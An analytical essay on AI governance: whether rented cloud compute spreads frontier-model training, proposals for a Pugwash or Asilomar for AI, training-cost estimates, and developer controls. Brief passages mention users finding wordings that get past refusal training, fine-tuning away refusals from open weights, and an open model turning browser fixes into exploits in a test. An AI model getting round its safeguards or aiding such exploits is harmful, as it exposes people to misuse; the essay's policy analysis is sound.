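# Cloud Access to Computing Power, the Difficulty of Governing Powerful Language Models, and the Proposal for a Pugwash or Asilomar for AI

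## What is the argument, and what does the proposal ask for?

A "Pugwash for AI" or "Asilomar for AI" is a proposed international meeting, or series of meetings, at which scientists would agree on how to develop powerful artificial intelligence safely, with legislation to follow. Both names refer to earlier meetings of scientists. In July 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons, and the talks grew into a series that still continues. In February 1975 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what precautions their own experiments on DNA needed.

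Supporters of a Pugwash or Asilomar for AI argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are hard to govern because no single company or country controls who builds them. On one view, cloud computing makes this worse because an organisation that could never afford its own data centre can rent part of somebody else's. If many organisations can build powerful models, a rule that binds only one of them does little, and some people conclude that scientists from many countries should first agree on common norms. In October 2026 a reader writing in Newsday's *Musings* (2026) asked AI companies and scientists to organise a meeting modelled on Asilomar. The News International reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) that two pioneers of the field had joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global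 oversight body.

No one seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), describe how AI capability spreads and then call for binding regulation. Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé, in *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), call for a new Pugwash but do not mention rented computing power, and neither does a second proposal by Chehadé, from 2024. The argument that leads from cloud access to a scientists' conference therefore combines parts from several sources, and it should not be attributed as a whole to any of these four writers.

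### The terms

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, which are set during training. The model guesses the next piece of a text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and its GPT-3 had 175 billion two years later.

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers often estimate it with a rule of thumb:

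training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of text

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The phrase "very large model" is imprecise because, by the same formula, two models with the same number of parameters can differ tenfold in training computation if one is trained on ten times as much text.

Operations on that scale need thousands of specialised chips working together. The *hyperscale cloud* consists of very large data centres whose owners, the hyperscalers, rent computing power to others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best known. Smaller specialist firms do the same, and the term *compute provider* covers them all.

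A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly defines frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Because this standard moves, a model can drop off the frontier without changing or becoming any less capable of harm. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies once people have them.

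A *norm* is a shared expectation about conduct that no law enforces. *Soft law* means written commitments, principles or guidelines that aren't legally binding, and *hard law* means binding statutes, regulations and treaties. AI is already subject to plenty of both. The soft law listed in Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* includes the voluntary codes of the G7 and ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) and ethics recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO. The European Union's legislation on high-risk applications and general-purpose systems is hard law.

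### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Anyone with enough money can rent computing power instead of building a data centre. (A factual claim.)
2. Many organisations can therefore train very large models. (Also factual, though it depends on what counts as "many" and "very large".)
3. Rules that one developer keeps leave the other developers free. (Factual. That one developer's restraint is therefore worth little is a judgement.)
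4. A national law leaves developers in other countries free. (Factual for the most part. How much this weakens the law is again a judgement.)
5. Effective agreement must therefore be international. (A judgement.)
6. Scientists and governments can reach norms sooner than treaties, so norms should come first. (A judgement, and partly a forecast.)

Many AI developers rent computing power because it spares them the up-front cost of the building, the power supply and the chips. They still have to pay for every hour of use, gather the data, and find engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one job for weeks. Renting therefore opens AI development at this scale to organisations that cannot build a data centre but can pay a very large bill and know how to use the machines. It is unclear whether there are many such organisations or only a few.

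Researchers had noticed that large models were spreading even before ChatGPT was released. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, drew up a timeline of publicly disclosed models on the scale of GPT-3 and found them "rapidly proliferating". They took this as a sign that there was a strong economic incentive to build such models and much prestige in announcing them. They also found that industry had taken over a larger share of the resource-intensive work from universities, whose researchers could typically use the larger models only through an interface that a company controlled.

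Much of AI governance has looked for risk in closed, well-known models that run on large clusters of chips which a government can track. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls this approach *Big Compute* and argues that it is going out of date. If so, laws that rely on finding a few big clusters will have the same weakness as voluntary promises.

Bremmer and Suleyman give the fullest account of how language models spread. Bremmer is a political scientist, and Suleyman was then running Inflection AI, which developed language models. They write that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth its size. Meta's Llama-1 model leaked online in March 2023, within days of its debut. Midrange models could run on computers rented for a few dollars an hour.

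Those rented computers are the closest the essay comes to the cloud argument, but they are not very close to it, because they run models that somebody has already trained. Bremmer and Suleyman never claim that renting lets many organisations train new models at the frontier. They say that the most powerful models still needed sophisticated hardware, and that outside China a handful of companies controlled the technology and jealously guarded their computing power. They thought those companies might keep their lead, or many smaller rivals might overtake them.

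Powerful language models can spread in three ways. An organisation might train a new frontier model, train a smaller one that matches the frontier of a few years ago, or copy a model that someone else has trained. Rented computing power matters enormously for training a new frontier model, less for training a smaller one, and hardly at all for copying, which only requires a download. Evidence that models are easy to copy therefore does not show that many organisations can train them.

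Employees of frontier AI companies have more recently attested to the weakness of one developer's restraint. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. They wrote that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government becomes involved.

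The signatories' reasoning differs from the cloud argument. They worry about a small group of leaders racing one another, and two competitors are enough for a race. The case for joint action could therefore hold even if very few organisations can train frontier models, but the kind of agreement worth seeking would change. A handful of companies in two or three countries could bargain directly and monitor one another, whereas several hundred developers could not and might have to settle for something looser, such as a norm.

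*Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for strict limits on the most powerful AI systems, holds that developers can generally get round a local ban by moving elsewhere. Bremmer and Suleyman are blunter and see little use in regulating AI in some countries while others leave it unregulated. Both statements are a little too strong. The EU's AI Act applies to companies based elsewhere if they put their models on the European market, so a developer who wants European customers has a reason to comply. A developer who does not sell there has no such reason, and neither does someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home.

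Agreement must be international if a single hold-out can do serious damage, as Bremmer and Suleyman believe. They point out that every country's effort on climate change adds to the total, whereas the safety of AI depends on the worst-governed country, company or technology. But this premise also makes an agreement based on unenforced norms look weak, because the developers most likely to cause harm are also the most likely to ignore them. There will probably be more such developers as more organisations become able to train powerful models. I see no way around this except to add some form of enforcement or show that the likely hold-outs are too weak to matter.

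Bremmer and Suleyman reach much the same conclusion. They welcome the pledges that seven leading developers, including Suleyman's own company, made in July 2023 to respect safety guidelines, but say these are no substitute for binding national and international regulation. They want at least three new regimes. A scientific body would establish facts and advise governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. An arrangement between the United States and China would limit their arms race, perhaps by monitoring advanced chips and data centres. A "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system, would respond when dangerous AI escaped control. Companies would sign the agreements alongside states, but states would keep the final veto. Bremmer and Suleyman, who best describe how AI capability spreads, are also sceptical of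 the nuclear arms control history that a new Pugwash would draw on. They think the comparison is becoming less apt, since private companies control AI systems and people can copy them far more easily than a bomb.

The case for starting with norms is mostly about time. An article in UN Today argues that a comprehensive treaty seems unrealistic and that governments will have to rebuild today's regulatory frameworks within years. The Pugwash organisation takes a related position in its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, which says that a single treaty or institution is unlikely to be enough, and that difficulties with verification (checking that another party is keeping a commitment) should not delay early agreement on core norms. But the same document treats legally binding prohibitions, export controls, voluntary standards and industry codes as layers of one system, so it supports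 agreeing on norms early without claiming that law should wait for them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, expects that some normative commitments may eventually become part of binding international law while others stay voluntary.

### Two versions of a new Pugwash

The six steps don't establish who should write the norms. Diplomats, companies or standards bodies could do it. The idea that scientists should write them comes from the two proposals that Chehadé contributed to, which differ more than one would expect from their shared name.

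Slaughter, who heads the think tank New America, once directed policy planning at the US State Department. Chehadé was chief executive from 2012 to 2016 of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. In their essay, which Project Syndicate first published in July 2023, they call for scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI. The group could build on principles or guidelines that the OECD, UNESCO, the EU and the US government had already produced. The new movement would mainly connect those involved, get them to agree on the necessary measures, and see that the measures took effect widely.

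Most of the essay is about institutions. Slaughter and Chehadé use a list, drawn up by a group of AI experts, of four jobs that international bodies might do: spread beneficial technology, harmonise regulation, ensure safe development and use, and manage geopolitical risks. They point to plans for a safety observatory, modelled on the IPCC, that would collect evidence of harm from many sources. Because a hub that gathers information cannot act quickly on it, they think the world also needs a multilateral institution with the power to make and carry out decisions, such as a functioning UN Security Council. They suggest spreading the benefits through a network of many local innovators around a few hubs.

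Their most original ideas concern regulation. They argue that AI is too broad and moves too fast for one central regulator, or even several. They propose "digital co-governance", a loose network of bodies in which governments, companies and others write norms and rules together. The model is the internet, where separate organisations look after web standards, policy debate and the system of addresses. As evidence that such bodies can handle political questions, they cite a case from 2022, when Ukraine pressed ICANN to remove Russia's .ru domain from the internet's master directory and the responsible authority declined.

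The internet example is weaker support than Slaughter and Chehadé suggest. Internet bodies have influence because everyone who wants to be reachable online needs an entry in a shared directory, but developers of language models need no such entry. The closest equivalent is probably the supply of advanced chips and large data centres, which they do not discuss. Oddly, they also assign no separate institution to managing geopolitical risks, which was the original Pugwash's main work.

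Nine months later, Chehadé (2024), writing alone, proposed something much smaller. *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy, the internet, and DNA*, published in the magazine *Fortune*, asks for a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists" with no more than two dozen members. They should come from all the key countries that develop advanced AI, and the public should be able to trust that they are free from special interests, geopolitical pressure and the profit motive. His model participant is Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI. The new proposal drops the philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians included in the earlier version.

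Under the proposal, scientists first write a framework of safeguards, companies then adopt it voluntarily, and governments pass laws based on it only where necessary. Chehadé wants scientists to lead because he rules out governments and companies. Governments cannot keep pace with the technology, and he feared that the EU's AI Act would be out of date by the time it took effect. National rules also stop at borders. Companies are competing too hard to put safety first. Both might misuse AI themselves, for example in surveillance or war. Scientists, in contrast, know their own creations, and he cites Pugwash, Asilomar and the early internet as proof that the method works.

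If safety is bound to be a low priority for most companies, as Chehadé says, it is hard to see why they would adopt the scientists' framework voluntarily. Public pressure or the threat of legislation might persuade them. But if they act because of that threat, governments matter from the start, and "only when necessary" could mean nearly always. The 2023 essay is less open to this objection because it includes an institution with real power, but it is more open to the objection that states have so far found such an institution hard to build.

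### One meeting or a standing series

People often mention Asilomar and Pugwash in the same breath, as Chehadé does. They were different kinds of undertaking.

Asilomar was a single meeting, held on 24–27 February 1975, about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. A committee of scientists had called for a gathering of "involved scientists" from around the world (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*). Researchers had already stopped certain experiments voluntarily, and they had to decide whether to resume and on what conditions. About 150 scientists took part, along with lawyers to advise on legal and ethical questions and 16 journalists to report on the meeting, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,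 1973-1980*. Many of the people setting the conditions would have to work under them, so they could carry out the agreed precautions in their own labs.

The physicists who went to Pugwash had no comparable power over nuclear weapons. Governments owned the weapons, and the scientists could only hope to persuade them. Twenty-two attended the first meeting, seven from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, and the rest from seven other countries. The organisation's own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describes a method that has stayed much the same. People meet in private and speak for themselves, never for a government or an employer. Many advise governments, or have held or will hold office, so ideas from the meetings reach officials quickly. Diplomats call such talks between informed private persons from rival states *unofficial diplomacy*,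 or Track II.

Such talks depend on repetition. By September 2002 Pugwash had held more than 275 conferences, symposia and workshops, with a total attendance of over 4,000. The large annual conference drew 150 to 250 people, while workshops of 20 to 50 dealt with particular problems. A council directs the organisation. According to its April 2026 charter (Pugwash, 2026), Pugwash has groups in more than thirty countries and regions and no formal membership. Its mission already includes emerging technologies, so anyone who proposes a new Pugwash for AI has to explain why the existing one is inadequate.

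The difference in design affects who should take part. An Asilomar for AI would have to include the people who train frontier models, and probably the executives who decide what they train, because nobody else could apply the rules immediately. A Pugwash for AI would need people whom officials in Washington and Beijing listen to, and it would need to keep them talking for years. Chehadé's two dozen scientists fit neither description well. He wants them to be independent of the companies, so they would be writing rules for other people's work. He also wants companies to act on those rules before governments do, so the channel to officials that made Pugwash distinctive would be used only at the end.

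## How many organisations can train a trillion-parameter model?

Rented computing power makes AI harder to govern only if it lets many more organisations train very large models. "Very large" usually means a trillion parameters, and at least seven companies have announced a model of that size since 2025. But parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to train. At least one of those models needed less than a tenth of the computation that Meta used in 2024 to train a model with fewer than half as many parameters.

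### What the training costs

The rule of thumb for training compute needs one change before it fits today's models:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses on each token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

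GPT-3 used all its parameters on every token. Most of the largest open-weight models now have a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which the network consists of many smaller "experts" and a routing component sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them at a time. Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated). The formula gives

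6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Now suppose that a developer trains a model that uses all its trillion parameters on every token, and that the training data comes to 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The second model needs about forty times as much computation as the first, though both have a trillion parameters.

If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, and rents for $2.50 an hour, training Kimi K2.5 would take 2 million chip-hours and cost $5 million. The other model would take 83 million chip-hours and cost $208 million. These costs are proportional to the rental price, which is only an assumption. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, provides a rough check. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that its training took about 3.6 × 10^25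 FLOP, which would cost around $60 million on these assumptions. Dario Amodei has put the actual cost at "a few $10M's", so the method seems about right, or perhaps a little high.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3 × 10^23 |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
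| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Hypothetical model using all its parameters | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has well under half as many parameters as Kimi K2.5 and took about thirteen times as much computation.

A model's size is also a poor guide to its quality. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares its 375-billion-parameter model, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, with four open-weight models released around the same time, most of them larger. The model came first or second on most tests of coding and of multi-step tasks with tools. Training compute is an imperfect measure too. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet the *A.X K2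 Technical Report* (2026) lists gains of more than 30 percentage points on some tests, which it attributes to better data.

The dollar figures cover one successful run. They leave out failed runs, the smaller experiments that engineers use to choose a design, data collection and cleaning, and salaries. They also count every chip-hour as equal, which is misleading. A single chip would need about 230 years to train Kimi K2.5. Four thousand chips could do it in three weeks, but only if they were joined by fast links, because they have to exchange results throughout the run. The same 4,000 chips would need more than two years to train the hypothetical model, and finishing in ten weeks would take about 50,000 chips.

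Mistral Large 4 is a real case to compare with these estimates. The French company Mistral trained the model, which has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, over roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That comes to nearly 6 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2.50 an hour, though Blackwell chips probably cost more than that to rent. A large company or a medium-sized government could easily afford that, but far fewer could keep 4,000 chips working together for two months and end up with a good model.

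### Who has done it

Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, last updated on 5 September 2026, lists 102 models, nearly all of them open-weight. Nine have a trillion parameters or more, and they come from four Chinese companies: five from Moonshot, two from Ant Group, and one each from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The largest is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), uses 104 billion of them at a time.

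Three more companies bring the total to seven. Alibaba previewed a model of 2.4 trillion parameters within days of Kimi K3's launch. Mistral had published the weights of Large 4 by 29 October, according to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Several other developers have come close to a trillion, with models such as Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters, and Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has 770 billion.

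This count leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models have generally been the strongest. Any list of trillion-parameter models has this gap, because the three companies rarely disclose how many parameters their models have.

A count by training compute brings them back in. Epoch AI looked for every publicly disclosed model that had taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. By mid-2025 it had found 33, from twelve developers:

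- seven American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection
- three Chinese: ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei
- one French, Mistral, and one Saudi, the oil company Aramco.

Only Mistral is both one of these twelve and one of the seven companies with trillion-parameter models. This is partly because most of the trillion-parameter models appeared after Epoch AI's count. Kimi K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens, which is only slightly more than it used for Kimi K2.5. But the first trillion-parameter Kimi models were well below that threshold, and many of the models above it probably have fewer parameters than those Kimi models.

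Together the two counts include eighteen organisations, of which eight are American, eight Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Although the two leading countries have the same number of organisations, their resources differ greatly. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

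Eighteen is a rough figure. It may be too high, because Aramco, Huawei and Inflection exceed 10^25 FLOP by a tenth or less and some of the estimates are uncertain. Where a developer had published too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores. When tried on models whose compute was known, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Inflection also no longer competes at the frontier, since Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff in 2024. The figure could instead be too low, because Epoch AI found 22 more models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently exclude, and outsiders cannot count models that a company or government keeps secret.

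A count of organisations that have trained such models also leaves out those that could but have chosen not to. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 as part of a national effort to give South Korea its own AI. The final run would have cost about $3 million on the assumptions used above, and a trillion-parameter version would not have cost much more. Dozens of companies and governments could probably do the same if they hired the right people. Many have little reason to, because they can download a better model than they would probably make.

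The number will rise as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If trends continue, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One developer may release several of these models. Twelve developers made the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and at the same ratio about eleven would make the 30 expected by the start of 2027.

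### Who rents and who owns

The evidence on who rents computing power is patchy. Some of the largest developers train on their own machines. Google and Meta have built data centres for many years, and xAI trained Grok-3 in a data centre it built in Memphis. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own European data centres. Amazon, the largest of the hyperscalers, developed Ergo in-house and rents computing power to others.

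OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that a company can reach the frontier by renting computing power. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on machines that Microsoft built and owned, and Anthropic has relied heavily on Amazon and Google. Neither company could have built comparable data centres when it started.

OpenAI and Anthropic rented computing power from companies that also invested in them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. These cloud providers chose which young companies to back and committed capacity to them for years ahead. Anyone with a credit card can rent a few chips by the hour, but access to tens of thousands of linked chips has usually depended on a negotiated partnership. Renting has therefore let a few very important newcomers into the field, with little sign that it has let in many more.

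Mistral may have rented computing power before building its own. Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train the first Mistral Large from the known cost of training and the prices of Scaleway, a French compute provider. This is consistent with renting but doesn't prove it. There is less evidence about the Chinese developers. Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business, but it is not clear whose machines trained the Kimi models.

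### How GPT-3 spread

Something similar happened on a smaller scale after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) examined the next two years through case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters on each token and had taken at least 10^23 FLOP to train.

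DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, within seven months. Deliberate copying took much longer. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, after a volunteer group called EleutherAI had tried and failed.

| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
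| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The cost estimates are uncertain, especially for GPT-3, whose final run might have cost between $5 million and $33 million. Even so, the final run became about seven times cheaper in two years, partly because Nvidia's newer chips were more efficient. Under the assumptions used for Kimi K2.5, a run of GPT-3's size would now cost around half a million dollars.

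In both cases, the total computing bill was about four times the cost of the final run. If that ratio still holds, the $5 million for a model like Kimi K2.5 becomes about $20 million, and the $208 million for the hypothetical model becomes roughly $800 million. The ratio comes from only two models and may well have changed since 2022, but it shows that a single run can cost far less than the total.

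Cottier concluded that computing power had been the main obstacle, followed by expertise. On average, developers spent an estimated sixteen times as much on computing as on salaries. Data was cheap by comparison, and researchers had published most of the necessary ideas. Skill and money could partly replace each other. With a computing budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven AI laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because it would have meant getting almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, a developer could have afforded mistakes and would have needed only about four people with two years' relevant experience between them.

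Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years had come from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes in partnership with a university or a state body. No university, very small company or independent group seemed to have built one alone. Anyone could already rent chips through the cloud, so access to them had clearly not been enough.

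Cottier ranked sponsored computing power second among the things that sped up the spread of large models, after the publicity about what GPT-3 could do and ahead of free software for training such models. Something similar happened at the frontier, where the owners of data centres backed OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

An organisation that trains a trillion-parameter model may still be well behind the leaders. Open-weight models help measure the gap because anyone can test them, and because everybody else can obtain models at least as capable as these.

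Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

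The gap depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it has fallen another day behind each day since. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Across these four models, the gap at release did not steadily narrow or widen.

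Other measurements mostly show a longer delay. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the delay averaged four months over the period from January to May 2026. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026 by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months before.

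Timing may explain part of the difference from Raschka's three months, since the cybersecurity comparison came out before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a similar delay in July, when its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in cybersecurity does seem to have narrowed.

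The measured delay also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can see the questions in a public test and may train for them, deliberately or not. If that explains the difference, scores on public tests make the followers look closer than they are.

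All these measurements compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. As Raschka points out, the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Open-weight models are therefore probably more than three months behind the leading companies' internal models, though outsiders can't say by how much.

A model can be three months behind and still rank second. Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index when Moonshot launched it in October, before publishing the weights. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. New models arrive often, and a short delay can cover several releases or almost none.

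### Training, matching and running

About twenty organisations have trained a very large model, counting the eighteen named above and a few that came close, and more could do so. Most of the twenty are in the United States or China, but companies in France, Saudi Arabia and South Korea have also done it.

Far fewer organisations can match the best models than can train one with a trillion parameters. In autumn 2026 the leading closed models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In its review of 2025, Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, counted four substantial providers of closed models and many more developers of open-weight ones. Moonshot has come closest to joining the leaders, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* stresses that it has done so with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

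According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), three Chinese companies released the three best open-weight models in the same week of April. Moonshot and Xiaomi scored 54 points and DeepSeek 52, compared with 60 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So between three and ten organisations can reach the frontier or follow it within about six months, depending on how close a model must be to count as a match. That is probably few enough for direct bargaining.

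Far more people can run or adapt somebody else's model than can train their own. In 2022 Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run a GPT-3-like model on their own setup. Generating 150 million words in a day with BLOOM, an open model of that size, would have cost about $240 in computing. Even the largest use that seemed practical would have cost about a fifth as much as developing the model.

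A trillion-parameter model is more demanding because the machine has to hold all its parameters in memory, including those it isn't using on a given token. At one byte per parameter, that takes a terabyte, roughly the memory of one server with eight high-end chips. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the server would rent for $20 an hour. The cloud has widened access most here, since hardly anybody owns such a server but almost any business can afford to rent one for a day. Smaller models need even less. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

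People who only run models can still do serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Anyone repeating this would not have to train a model, because Z.ai has already trained GLM-5.3 and published its weights.

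## How much can one developer's restraint achieve?

Once Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, it could no longer decide who used the model or for what. A developer that keeps its weights private has more choices. For example, it can hold a finished model back for months or give it to a few partners first, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

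After release, the strongest control is to run the model only on servers that the developer manages. Customers send requests through an API (an interface between their software and the developer's) and never receive the model's parameters. The developer can therefore keep logs, close accounts and tighten its safeguards at any time. Its terms of use list forbidden purposes, which matters mainly because it gives the developer grounds to end a customer's access. In refusal training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it usually declines similar requests, although users keep finding wordings that get round this. The most drastic control is a pause, in which the developer stops training or testing new models.

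Developers usually combine these controls. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* tied the model's release to stronger safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do much less. The downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but anyone who has the weights can train it further until the refusals disappear.

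### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI first tried delaying a model's release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, looking for signs of misuse in between, an approach it called *staged release*.

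OpenAI's staged release went against the custom of the field. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane describes how researchers earn standing by publishing papers, and how their colleagues expect them to put the code and the trained model online as well. Nobody owns the ideas in a published paper, so other researchers didn't need OpenAI's permission to repeat its work. Shevlane concludes that staged release depends on coordination, because it lasts only as long as everyone else who can build the model also holds back.

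At first, other developers also held back. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. In August, two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size. They trained it with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google provided for free.

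The Brown copy fits the cloud argument better than most events at today's frontier, because two people without a data centre released a version of a model that a company had decided to withhold. But they shortened the nine-month delay by only about eleven weeks. OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay had prevented harm or that there had been little harm to prevent.

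When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and let approved applicants use the model through an API. This let OpenAI see what customers were doing and change the rules later. GPT-3's size also helped, since few others could afford to train or even run such a model. Shevlane calls this protection a "compute moat".

In October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and elsewhere met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues reported the discussion in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Participants suggested that OpenAI and other leading developers might have only six to nine months before others reproduced their results. They widely agreed that the leading developers should use that time to set norms for the field.

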